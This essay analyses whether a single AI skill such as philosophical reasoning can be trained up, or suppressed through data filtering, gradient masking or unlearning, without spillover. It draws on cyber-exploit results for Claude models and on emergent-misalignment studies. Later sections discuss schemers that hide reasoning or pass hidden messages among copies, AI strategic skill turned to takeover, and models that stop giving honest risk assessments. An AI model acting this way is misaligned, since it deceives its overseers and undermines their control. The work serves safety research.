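The selection procedure was easier to reuse on another model than on another subject. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same steps with gpt-oss-120b. They generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour, ranked the groups and submitted programs from each part of a problem in turn, and reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 olympiad. But the method only works if the answers can be run and their behaviour compared. OpenAI could not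 use such tactics even on HackerRank Astra, a set of practical programming projects, because it has no public test cases. They would be even less useful in philosophy.

### Where Mythos Preview's cyber skill came from

Eight months after the release of gpt-oss, Anthropic's general model Claude Mythos Preview showed a sharp rise in cyber skill, although Anthropic had not deliberately trained it for this. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model finds security flaws in software and writes exploits, which are programs that take advantage of them. In one experiment, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

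Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic write that the company did not explicitly train the model to do this. They attribute the skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model better at repairing flaws. This would be a very large positive spillover from broad skills to one that nobody had targeted.

The evidence for this explanation is Anthropic's own account, which includes no experiment that removed part of the training to see whether the cyber skill disappeared. The word "explicitly" also allows that the model had a good deal of relevant practice, because ordinary programming work includes finding and fixing security flaws.

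Outside evidence is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that Mythos Preview was a step up from earlier models in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. If two companies' general models reached a similar level at about the same time, they plausibly had a shared cause, such as better coding and autonomy. Both companies may also have trained their models on more security work than they have disclosed.

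Targeted training hardly improved gpt-oss's cyber skill because the model lacked persistence and skill with tools. Mythos Preview improved at cyber attacks after Anthropic had made it better at long tasks in general. Cyber skill therefore seems to depend heavily on general components, much as the composite tasks in Michaud and colleagues' parity experiments depended on their component tasks.

A general improvement raised cyber skill, but no one has shown that training on cyber attacks alone would raise everything else. It probably would to some extent, because a large gain would require training the general skills the model lacks, and those would also help with AI research, which involves long stretches of work with code and tools. Philosophical argument requires less autonomy. A model can write a complete objection in one reply, so a team could improve its arguments without training the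 skills an agent needs to work for hours.

### Systems built narrow from the start

Chess engines and protein-structure predictors are the clearest examples of systems that have one capability without the others. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) takes the position of the pieces as input and returns a rating for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Its AlphaFold 2 (2020) takes a protein's amino acid sequence and returns the protein's three-dimensional shape. However good either system becomes, it can't write a program or discuss ethics, because neither is designed to output text.

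Chess and protein structure have properties that make this possible. In chess, everything that matters is on the board, apart from a few facts such as whether the king has moved, so a player needs no knowledge of other subjects. The rules also determine who has won, so AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself and learn from every result. Protein structure has no such rules, but laboratories had already measured the shapes of roughly 170,000 proteins. DeepMind could train a model on those measurements and check its predictions against new ones.

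Philosophical argument has none of these advantages. An answer to whether it is wrong to break a promise can draw on law, psychology, family life or game theory, and it has to be in language. A developer who trained a model from scratch on philosophy alone would have far too little text to teach it even ordinary English. In practice, the developer therefore has to start with a model already trained on a wide range of subjects, and can choose only what to add to it.

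Forecasting falls between the two cases. A model can learn from outcomes, but useful information about an election or a war can come from almost anywhere, so a good forecaster needs broad knowledge. A weather model doesn't need it because its inputs are measurements of the atmosphere. So a narrow system may be possible for some kinds of forecasting, though probably not for the political and technological questions that interest safety researchers.

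Even completely narrow systems with no skills in common can share methods or ideas. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go with one algorithm and a separately trained network for each game. A network trained on chess was useless at Go, so s was zero, while r between the games was high. Self-play didn't help with predicting protein structures, a task with no opponent or winner, so AlphaFold 2 needed a different design and different data. But that design relied heavily on attention, a mechanism that researchers first developed for translation and that is now central to modern language models.

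Developers can also attach a narrow system to a general one. A language model that can call a chess engine plays excellent chess without any change to its own parameters. This is perhaps the cleanest way to add a single skill, but it requires a separate program that already has the skill, and nobody has such a program for philosophy.

### Unintended changes in behaviour

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change how a model behaves outside that task. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code and also responded in toxic and harmful ways to general prompts unrelated to programming. The effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

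In the control experiments, models fine-tuned on secure code did not become harmful, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the effect. Models fine-tuned on insecure code presented as educational did not become harmful either, so the flaws alone were not enough. The effect also depended on what the examples implied about the assistant, which is being helpful when it writes flawed code for a lesson but not when it gives such code to someone who expects it to work.

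*Re-Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up to that work, describes the change as an erosion of the models' earlier safety training. On this view, the change resembles the forgetting seen in other experiments, except that the model loses a way of behaving instead of a skill. Ordinary forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning on secure code should then have caused some of the same damage.

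These results concern what a model tends to do. GPT-4o could presumably have written hostile replies before the fine-tuning, since being rude or giving bad advice takes no special ability. The training made such replies more common. Counting them measures a change in how the model uses its abilities, but does not show whether it became better or worse at mathematics, coding or research.

A model's dispositions can also change broadly while its capabilities stay nearly the same. Before working on biology and cyber attacks, Wallace and colleagues trained a copy of gpt-oss to stop refusing harmful requests. Its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell almost to zero, but its score on the GPQA science questions barely changed. A broad change in behaviour therefore does not prove that abilities have spread or disappeared.

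Emergent misalignment is still indirect evidence about capabilities, because some dispositions affect performance. For example, giving up too early was one of the main reasons gpt-oss failed at cyber challenges. If narrow training can change a model's general attitude towards its users, it may also change how carefully the model works in every subject. Training on philosophy could then raise a code score by making the model more persistent, without teaching it anything about code. Betley and colleagues' result makes such spillover more believable, but only testing the other skills can show whether it occurs.

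The educational control also suggests a precaution when training a model on philosophy. The training data may need to include bad arguments so that the model learns to recognise them. If the data presents these as the assistant's sincere answers, the model might learn to argue carelessly or dishonestly on other subjects too. Clearly labelling them as bad reasoning would probably reduce that risk, though no one appears to have tested this with philosophical arguments.

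## Holding one capability back while the rest advance

A developer could also make a model's skills uneven by improving all but one. A safety team could keep a model bad at AI research while its other skills improve, rather than look for training that improves only philosophy. Several teams have tried this with other subjects, mainly to build capable models that would be of little use to someone making a biological weapon.

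Their experiments are also evidence about whether skills are separable. Suppose one model is trained on a large collection of text, and another on the same text with the medicine filtered out. The unfiltered model is in effect the filtered one with medicine added, so if the two are equally good at law, learning medicine did nothing for law and s is zero. The comparison is slightly biased, because the filtered model is usually trained on more text about other subjects to replace the medical text, and that extra training could hide a small benefit of learning medicine.

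### Filtering the training data

The most direct method is to remove text about a topic before pretraining. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for knowledge related to biological threats. They first searched every document for a list of technical terms and kept the roughly 92% that had hardly any. In some versions of the filter, they then used a small language model, which they had trained partly on examples labelled by experts, to decide which of the rest to reject. This second step used 0.83% as much computing power as training the main model. The strictest version skipped it and discarded every document that the word search had flagged.

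The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The main test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about facts that are harmless in themselves but related to biological threats. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so the team also used a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects and common sense did not appear to decline.

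However, the models had only modest knowledge to lose. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the original test, which is barely above the score from always picking the longest answer.

Filtering out a whole document is wasteful when only one sentence is about the unwanted topic. Leaving that sentence in is also risky, since models can learn from fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject.

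Their classifier uses the words on both sides of each token to label it as medical or not, because a word like "virus" can refer to a disease or to software. The stricter version of the method replaces every medical token with a blank marker during training and doesn't train the model to predict it. The milder version leaves the medical tokens in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them.

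Rathi and Radford measured the effect of filtering by how much computing power an ordinary model would need to predict medical text equally well. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, this was about 1/7,000 of the computing power used to train the filtered one. With document filtering, it was about 1/30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one of them described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

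Token filtering lowered the biology score slightly and had no visible effect on other sciences or non-science subjects. On this evidence, s is close to zero between medicine and most subjects, and somewhat above zero between medicine and biology. When Rathi and Radford varied the strictness of the filters, token filtering harmed biology less than document filtering did for the same loss in medicine. Some of the collateral damage from document filtering therefore comes from imprecise filters rather than dependence between the subjects.

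### Confining a topic to removable parameters

Any filter will miss some text. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, lets the model learn the unwanted topic but confines it to a small part of the network, which the developers then delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed an improved version at Anthropic and its fellows programme, called selective gradient masking. To remove biology, they reserved 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer, along with one of the 32 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Training then depended on the label of the text:

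- Text labelled as biology changed only the reserved parameters.
- For a tenth of the other text, the model ran with the reserved parameters switched off, so that it learned to work without them.
- The remaining text trained the whole model as usual.

At the end, the team set the reserved parameters to zero.

The remaining text always includes some biology that the labels missed. Once the reserved parameters have begun to specialise, this unlabelled biology should mostly change them too. Shilov and colleagues tested this on a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the capability to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked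 into the rest of the network.

Their more realistic experiment removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The masked model was worse at predicting biology than a model trained without biology articles, and worse than one trained without medicine, chemistry and earth science articles as well. But it needed 5 to 6% more computing power to reach the same level on general subjects.

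Removing only the biology articles also made the model slightly worse at medicine, chemistry and earth science, so learning biology must have had positive spillover to those subjects. The filtered model did slightly better than the unfiltered one on culture, geography and history, because more of its training was on those subjects.

*Gradient Routing* (2024) applied the original method to 20 words and word fragments related to virology in a 0.7-billion-parameter model. After some retraining on virology, the model's prediction error was 0.182 higher on text related to biological threats and 0.032 higher on general educational text. The collateral increase was therefore roughly 18% of the increase on the target text, though the general text presumably included some biology.

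### Unlearning after training

Filtering and gradient routing require the developer to train a model from scratch. Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge of a topic from a finished model, which takes far less compute. A common method, RMU, fine-tunes the model so that its internal representations of text on the unwanted topic move towards a random pattern, while its representations of other text stay the same. Another method, circuit breaking, pushes the representations of unwanted text away from their original direction.

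Fine-tuning easily restores the knowledge after both. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each version of their Wikipedia model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as the unfiltered model did. The original training data contained about 137 million biology tokens (3.7% of 3.7 billion).

| How the team removed biology | Biology tokens needed to restore it | Share of the original amount |
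|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 million | 9% |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million | 62% |
| Filtering out related subjects too | 92 million | 67% |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million | 67% |

The difference resembles the one between eliciting an ability and teaching it. After RMU, the model needed so little data to recover that most of its knowledge of biology must still have been latent, while the filtered models had to learn biology almost from the beginning. Rathi and Radford found a similar gap in their 1.8-billion-parameter models, where restoring medical knowledge took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU.

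O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the unlearned models withstood. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working even when the fine-tuning text came from Wikipedia and was unrelated to biological threats. Michaud and colleagues' pruned networks also often recovered a deleted skill after a little retraining.

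Filtering separated biology from most other subjects quite cleanly, so a network can learn them separately. It seems very difficult to find and remove one subject after a network has learned them together, but the failures of unlearning don't show that the skills themselves are inseparable.

### Cyber skill in Claude Opus models

When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026, it wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, but it did not describe those efforts. The model was notably better than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, at software engineering, especially on the hardest tasks. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises the model's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) as showing cyber skill similar to Opus 4.6's and far below Claude Mythos Preview's.

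If the attempt to hold back cyber skill succeeded, programming would improve while cyber skill stayed level. But cyber skill might also have stayed level without any special effort, because not every skill improves with every release. To find out whether the effort made a difference, Anthropic would have to compare Opus 4.7 with a copy trained the same way but without the reduction.

For the next two Opus models, Anthropic described a milder approach. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* explains that the company intentionally avoided training Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cyber tasks. Opus 5 nevertheless improved substantially at them, which Anthropic attributes to greater general capability, the same explanation it gave for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares it with Opus 4.8 and with Mythos 5, the company's strongest cyber model at the time. Anthropic ran these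 tests with its safeguards switched off:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source programs in which the model made a memory fault occur | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Complete exploits for those programs | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Working exploits for Firefox, in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Complete exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Simulated attacks in several stages, share completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

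Opus 5 was almost exactly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws, but clearly worse at turning them into working exploits. The gap was narrower in outside tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which tried an early version of Opus 5 on simulated company networks and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5. The early version completed an attack on one of these networks in eight of ten attempts.

Anthropic avoided cyber training for both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, yet the number of working Firefox exploits rose sixfold between them. Leaving out the targeted training therefore did little to hold the skill back while general ability was rising. The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is harder to interpret. Opus 5 is weaker at exploits, but Anthropic considers the two models comparable in AI research, so the gap is somewhat specific to cyber skills. The lack of cyber training might explain it, but so might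 differences in model size or the rest of their training.

### Facts and skills

Virology and the search for software flaws differ in how much they overlap with other capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on scientific knowledge because that knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training data. For example, the correct dose of a drug appears in relatively few documents, and a model that has read none of them can't work out the dose from general knowledge of chemistry.

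Finding a flaw in software is different because it requires the ability to follow what a program does with its input, which a model also needs to write software properly or repair it. For example, a program might reserve space for a name of 256 characters and then copy in whatever the user types without checking its length. A longer name will overwrite whatever comes next in memory. A filter could remove every article about computer security from the training data and leave the ability to find this flaw intact. To remove that ability, it would have to discard a large amount of ordinary code, which would make the model a worse programmer.

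Gradient routing has the same problem, since someone must decide which text belongs to the unwanted skill. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that some text improves a capability without containing knowledge of the subject. For flaw-finding, such text could include much of the code and technical discussion on the internet.

In one experiment, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and asked each one with and without a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models performed well when they had the passage. Filtering had removed the facts but left the general skill of reading a technical text and drawing the right conclusion. An agent with a search tool could therefore recover much of what filtering removed, at least where the information is public.

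The Spanish experiment suggests that the distinction between facts and skills is too simple. Speaking a language is a skill, yet Shilov and colleagues removed Spanish with little damage to the model's English. Spanish text is easy to recognise, and a model can tell a story in English without Spanish. How much material the target shares with the capabilities being kept probably matters more than whether it is a fact or a skill. By that standard, most of virology is fairly separable, biology overlaps a little with medicine, and flaw-finding overlaps heavily with programming.

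The evidence that some knowledge can be removed separately is stronger than the evidence that cyber skill can't be. In controlled experiments, three teams removed knowledge with small losses in neighbouring subjects and almost none in more distant ones. The case that cyber skill can't be separated rests mostly on Anthropic's account of its own models and on the plausible argument that cyber work uses mostly the same skills as programming. Avoiding cyber training is also a much weaker intervention than filtering or gradient masking, so its failure doesn't show that a stronger attempt would fail. Writing an exploit may be easier to separate than finding the flaw, because exploit writing depends more on specialist techniques.

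AI research is probably closer to cyber skill than to virology. Filtering papers on how to train language models from the training data would put a model at a disadvantage at first. But much of the work is programming, statistics and deciding which experiment to run, and the model could read the papers when it needed them if it had access to them.

### Untested at frontier scale

The largest model in these controlled experiments had 6.9 billion parameters and was less capable than other open models of its size. O'Brien and colleagues left out instruction tuning and tested knowledge only with multiple-choice questions. None of the teams put a filtered model through the long RL runs that teach frontier models to reason at length and use tools. A filtered model trained this way might learn to work out missing facts from related ones, which a model that answers without reasoning first can't do.

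The trends with model size are partly encouraging. Token filtering became more effective as Rathi and Radford's models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and in Shilov and colleagues' experiments the larger models leaked less. But larger models also needed less retraining, relative to their original training, to recover what they had missed. Extending any of these trends to a frontier model assumes that it holds over a range of sizes many times wider than the teams measured.

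By August 2025, several AI companies had said that they filter harmful content out of their pretraining data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none had given precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result.

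## Whether partial selectivity is enough to help safety research

The researchers who want to speed up philosophical or strategic skill are trying to make AIs good at these skills before the AIs become dangerous in other ways, above all before they can automate AI research. A method with some spillover into other capabilities could still achieve that, depending on how much spillover there is and on what AI companies do with the improved models.

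### The proposals

The most detailed proposal is Redwood Research's February 2026 essay *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* It concerns the point at which a company lets AIs do nearly all of its safety research and make most of its strategic decisions because people have become too slow. Redwood Research recommends handing over to AIs that are only slightly more capable than the job requires. Weaker AIs are easier to oversee and less likely to be schemers, which secretly work against their developers while appearing cooperative.

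But these AIs would still have to be about as good as top human experts at safety research, at anticipating problems, and at making decisions when feedback is poor. Redwood Research expects companies to neglect some of these skills. The longer AIs take to acquire them, the more capable they will be in every other way by the time of the handoff. Redwood Research therefore wants AIs to become able to do all safety work earlier relative to more dangerous milestones. It would prefer not to bring those milestones forward, but concedes that "some general acceleration might be unavoidable".

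The suggested methods are familiar. A team could pay people for examples and ratings of conceptual work, build RL tasks that exercise the skill, or test which subjects transfer to it and train heavily on those.

Some of this work has begun. Manifund's funding request *Acausal safety fund a team to do research and interventions* lists a project to improve the conceptual reasoning of language models through elicitation and fine-tuning. Caspar Oesterheld, one of the researchers behind the Conceptual Reasoning Index, hopes that AIs will give good advice on questions such as how to organise society. But MATS's project description *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)* says that many of the necessary skills, such as coding and some kinds of forecasting, also cause AI risk, and that companies work on them anyway.

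In *Increasing AI strategic competence as a safety approach*, Wei Dai suggests making AIs better at high-level strategy. Such AIs might realise that recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build ever more capable AIs, is too dangerous for now, and then help people arrange a worldwide pause. Dai had previously focused on making AIs better at philosophy, but thinks this may be too hard. Strategy, like philosophy, gets little feedback from reality, but people have a clearer idea of what good strategy is, and AIs could build up to it from simpler kinds of strategy that are easier to train.

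Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* applies the same idea to governments. An international project would have a monopoly on very large training runs meant to automate AI research or chip design, or to produce catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still train large models for other purposes. Governments would use grants, prizes and advance purchase commitments to encourage what Forethought calls "artificial wisdom", which includes forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation, and finding agreements that benefit both sides. Forethought thinks it could be worth accepting slightly more risk from dangerous capabilities to get more of these helpful capabilities.

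### What a partly selective improvement would gain

Critics of these proposals fear that better conceptual reasoning would spill over into AI research or scheming. Defenders reply that partial transfer is acceptable as long as the dangerous skill rises less than the conceptual one. An invented model makes this exact. Put both skills on a common scale, where they rise together as models become more capable in general:

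conceptual skill = g + b

dangerous skill = g + s × b

Here g is general capability, b is the targeted boost to conceptual skill, and s is the spillover ratio. Suppose AIs can take over safety research once their conceptual skill reaches 100, and a safety team boosts it by 10 points with s = 0.4.

| | General capability | Conceptual skill | Dangerous skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| No boost | 100 | 100 | 100 |
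| Boost, and developers stop at conceptual skill 100 | 90 | 100 | 94 |
| Boost, and developers stop halfway between | 95 | 105 | 99 |
| Boost, and developers continue to the same general capability | 100 | 110 | 104 |

If developers stop as soon as conceptual skill is good enough, the boost lowers danger from 100 to 94. If they carry on regardless, it raises danger to 104. More generally, if developers give up general capability equal to a share a of the boost, danger changes by

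(s − a) × b

The boost therefore reduces danger only if a is larger than s. If s is 0.4, developers have to give up more than four points of general capability to reduce danger. If s is 1, even stopping at 100 leaves danger unchanged. Forgetting could make s negative, which would reduce danger whatever the developers did, but nobody plans to rely on it.

RL on mathematics produced an s of about 0.4 for code in a 14-billion-parameter model. Nobody has measured s between philosophy and AI research.

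Using the same numbers, suppose that general capability starts at 90 and rises by one point a month. Without the boost, both skills reach 100 in month ten. With a boost at the start, conceptual skill reaches 100 immediately and dangerous skill reaches it in month six. The boost gives safety researchers six months, instead of none, in which AIs can do their conceptual work but are still below the dangerous level. But it also means the dangerous level arrives four months earlier.

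Critics care most about those four months because there would be less time to campaign for a pause, raise money for a new line of research, and develop technology to verify how companies use their computing power. Even a method that advances safety research more than AI research can do more harm than good if the most important work has to happen in sequence and adding people can't speed it up.

How the six months compare with the four depends on the kind of work. Redwood Research thinks that AIs at the level of top human experts might run more than 30 times as fast as people. At 30 times human speed, an AI could do 15 years of consecutive thinking in six months, so the exchange could be very good for research. The exchange is much worse for a treaty, because legislatures and construction sites won't speed up that much.

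The six months are also useful to a developer that never stops training, if it uses the AIs for safety work during that time. But the developer could instead use them to speed up its own AI research. If this raised the pace to 1.5 points a month, the gap would shrink from six months to four.

### Whether safety and AI research have the same bottlenecks

All of this assumes that s is well below 1. Critics doubt this because the weaknesses that make current models poor at safety research also make them poor at AI research. Models often judge evidence badly, struggle with messy conceptual problems, and are unreliable when no one can check the answer. An AI that writes flawless code but chooses uninformative experiments will make slow progress, and it might need better judgement in general to improve. A model may also have to get better at reasoning about messy problems in general before it can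 get much better at philosophy.

The linear model above can't represent this argument, because it treats s as a constant. Suppose instead that AI research needs both engineering and judgement, and that the weaker of the two sets the overall level. An AI model with 100 in engineering and 90 in judgement then scores 90 at AI research. Training on philosophy that adds 10 points of judgement raises that score to 100, so s is 1. If engineering is 80 instead, the same training adds nothing to AI research and s is zero. So s could be close to zero for one generation of models and close to 1 for the next.

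One reason to work on conceptual skill is that companies will advance skills that are easy to check, such as engineering, faster than judgement. But if AI research needs both, judgement will then limit AI research too, and improving it as proposed will speed that research up.

The best reply is that AI research can substitute trial and error for good judgement, since a company can try a hundred ideas on small models and keep the ones that work. Experiments can't settle whether a moral theory is true or how a society should treat digital minds, so these questions depend much more on the quality of the reasoning. Computing power also limits AI research, and better philosophy doesn't produce any. Both points suggest that s is below 1, but not that it is close to zero.

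Redwood Research's views give the critics some support. It expects substantial transfer between different types of training by the time AIs are capable enough for a handoff. It mentions this as good news, since training on unexpected subjects might then improve conceptual skill, but training on conceptual skill can also improve AI research ability. It also lists easily scored subjects that might help, including forecasting, games with uncertain rules, and some kinds of research taste (the ability to tell which research is worth doing). Training on research taste would be close to training on AI research directly.

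Skills are hard to sort into helpful and dangerous ones. For example, Forethought lists forecasting among the capabilities to encourage, while MATS counts some kinds of it among those that cause risk. A team that wanted a low s would probably do better to train on ethics or decision theory, though these are harder to grade.

### Scheming and strategy

Defenders of an early handoff often treat scheming as the dangerous skill, and s may be lower for scheming. To deceive its developers for long, an AI would have to reason in ways they can't read, pass hidden messages to other copies of itself, or disguise its internal activity. Practice at philosophical argument doesn't obviously teach any of these. If it doesn't, a model that gained its conceptual skill through a targeted boost would be worse at scheming, and therefore safer, than an equally skilled model that didn't.

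That comparison covers only what a model can do, but a boost to conceptual reasoning might also make the model more willing to scheme. A model could have aims that conflict with its developers' and not have noticed, because it rarely reflects on them or thinks far ahead. Better conceptual reasoning might lead it to notice the conflict. For such a model, the boost could do more harm than the same amount of general progress, so the equivalent of s for willingness could be above 1.

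Dai's proposal hardly depends on selectivity. Someone good at planning a worldwide pause is probably also good at planning a takeover, so s between the helpful and harmful uses of strategy may be close to 1. The protection comes from the AI's choice of which plan to carry out. Dai recommends the approach only for someone fairly confident that near-human-level AIs have the right aims, and warns that it could otherwise help those AIs take over.

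Even well-meaning AIs might not make much difference. One commenter on Dai's post points out that plenty of people already understand the danger and can't get the world to coordinate. AIs could have more influence, but companies would also have strategic AIs, probably better ones, and could use them to lobby against a pause.

### Whether developers would stop earlier

The case for an early handoff usually assumes a fairly responsible company that is up to a year ahead of its rivals. In one version, the company has three months to do conceptual work that would take people 25 to 125 years, so it must work 100 to 500 times as fast as they would. If people checked every step, the work might go only ten times as fast, so the company has to trust its AIs with most decisions. If its AIs were better at conceptual work, the company could trust a weaker model with those decisions and would have more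 time to test that model first.

A company could depart from this plan. It might train until a fixed date and hand over whatever model it had by then, as in the last row of the table, where danger rises to 104. Or it might never hand over. How fast people can check the work would then limit progress, so better conceptual skill would add little useful work but still bring the spillover.

Redwood Research expects a bias in the wrong direction, because letting AIs take over decisions sounds more alarming than training a more powerful model. Companies may therefore postpone handing over decisions while they continue to train more powerful models. Company leaders may also ignore an AI's advice to slow down. A commenter on Dai's post worries about a worse outcome, in which companies train their models until the models no longer give accurate assessments of the risk.

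A company that wanted to stop early would need to know when to stop. The gain in the table is only six points. If the company can't tell a conceptual skill of 100 from one of 106, and continues to 106 to be safe, dangerous skill rises from 94 to 100, which erases the gain. Redwood Research thinks tests of conceptual skill will be hard to build, especially in a rush, because checking several years' worth of philosophical work can take people almost as long as doing it. Better measurement would therefore make partial selectivity more useful, and improving it may have less spillover than training does.

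Forethought would rely on the law rather than companies' good intentions. Only a handful of companies could afford training runs above its proposed threshold, so inspectors could watch each one closely. Penalties could include prison or a ban on further training. The line between allowed and forbidden models would still be hard to draw, since a model that reasons well about evidence is useful in AI research whatever its developer intended. Forethought also recognises that a third party might fine-tune an allowed model into a forbidden one, so the plan requires selectivity to last through other people's training as well as the developer's.

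Stopping early does not protect against a company's leaders or a government using an AI's strategic skill to seize power illegally. Oversight helps against a scheming AI, but the people in charge control that oversight and could switch it off.

### When a rival reuses the method

Even if the first company stops early, another company can apply the same method to AI research. In the invented model, suppose a rival's general capability is 85 and also rises by one point a month. Without the method, its AI research skill reaches 100 in month 15. If it copies the method with an r of 0.5, it gains half of the 10-point boost, or five points, and reaches 100 in month 10, five months sooner. The first company cannot undo this speedup through anything it does with its own model.

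The first company could still gain time. Its AIs are ready for safety work in month zero instead of month ten, so they have ten months before the rival reaches the dangerous level, compared with five if nobody had developed the method. With an r of 1.2, however, the rival gains 12 points and reaches that level in month three, which leaves the safety AIs only three months. In this model, an r below 1 is enough for them to gain time, just as an s below 1 is enough for a developer that stops early. People outside the company lose time whenever r is above zero.

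Critics expect reuse to be hard to prevent, because even a vague description of a technique can let another team reproduce it. They cite "Let's think step by step", the prompt that preceded today's reasoning models. One critic has said they would change their mind if they saw successful examples of improving a narrow capability in language models without a mechanism that would also work in other domains.

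That standard is demanding because it requires both a low r and a low s. A method that relied mainly on expert ratings of philosophy would probably come closest to meeting it. More practically, the critics suggest that teams in this field invite others to look for dangerous uses of their work and decide in advance how to handle anything risky they find.

Reuse can sometimes be beneficial. Forethought notes that a country can benefit when its rival also has AIs that are good at finding mutually beneficial agreements. The same may be true of conceptual skill, since a rival that understood the risks better might be more careful. A safety team would therefore want others to copy the finished skill but not the training method. Sharing access to a model comes closer to this than publishing how it was made, though a rival could still train its own model on that model's answers.

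### Neglect, and whether scale will do the work anyway

These drawbacks would be easier to accept if no one else were going to improve conceptual skill in time. Redwood Research expects commercial pressure to solve part of the problem, because customers also want AIs to do work that is fairly hard to check. Methods developed for that work might also help with philosophy. But companies respond most strongly to failures that quickly affect their revenue, and few customers will leave because a model reasons badly about decision theory. Companies may also train mainly on tasks that are easy to check and hope that the results transfer. Redwood Research thinks this could produce AIs that are far more capable than necessary by the time they are any good at safety research.

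*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of one plan for a handoff, says that if safety work needs conceptual research that is hard to check, and AIs are comparatively very bad at it, the first AIs ready for a handoff may already speed up AI research enormously.

Critics think the skill will probably develop without help, either because larger models reason better about everything or because companies deliberately train research taste. Several commenters on Dai's post say much the same about strategic competence. Rising scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index give this view some support. But one AI 2040 co-author agrees in *AI 2040 Plan A* that making AIs philosophically competent enough to handle these problems may be very difficult and may not happen by default.

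Scaling could eventually give AIs the conceptual skill they need, but too late. Suppose that conceptual skill is always 15 points below general capability. Without a boost, AIs are ready for safety research when their general capability and dangerous skill are both at 115. With the boost, they are ready when their general capability is 105 and their dangerous skill is 109. Dangerous skill is again six points lower with the boost, but that difference could matter much more if AIs start to do AI research without people at around this level.

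The neglect argument also has to be consistent with the bottleneck argument. If conceptual reasoning were an obvious bottleneck for AI research, companies would have an enormous incentive to improve it, and a small safety team would add little, good or bad. If it had almost nothing to do with AI research, companies would neglect it and s would be low. The worrying case is in between, where a skill is very useful for AI research but gets little attention because no one has a quick way to measure it. A safety team that built a good benchmark or grader would remove the main obstacle to improving it for everyone.

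Conceptual reasoning might be such a skill. But Cooper and colleagues include researchers at Anthropic, so at least one leading company is already paying it some attention. It therefore seems less neglected, and further outside work on it seems likely to have less effect.

Critics also say that some defenders of this research contradict themselves. These defenders claim that conceptual reasoning is neglected and easy to improve, but also that outsiders can't speed up AI progress because companies have already found all the easy improvements. Both claims can be true only if work on conceptual reasoning overlaps little with work on general AI capabilities, so defenders can't use them as an independent argument that spillover is harmless.

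### Trust as the other requirement

A model that was brilliant at philosophy would be of limited use for safety research if nobody could trust it, and critics think trust is the harder problem. Current models sometimes flatter users, say things they have reason to think are false, or ignore their developers' guidelines. People can't easily check philosophical work, so an AI with these habits could do a lot of damage if people handed research over to it, and greater skill would make its mistakes more persuasive. Critics would rather work directly on alignment, getting AIs to have the aims their developers intend. One example is making models less aware of when they are being tested, which probably has little spillover into AI research.

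Redwood Research agrees that a handoff needs both skill and alignment. It thinks that, if companies continue as they are, AIs that aren't aligned, wise or competent enough pose somewhat more of the risk than schemers do. It expects schemers to account for most of the remaining risk at a careful company with months of lead time.

Better conceptual skill could help both careful and careless companies. A careful company could hand over to a weaker model, which is less likely to scheme. A careless company would get AIs with better judgement, but it would also be more likely to keep training and end up with a dangerous skill of 104.

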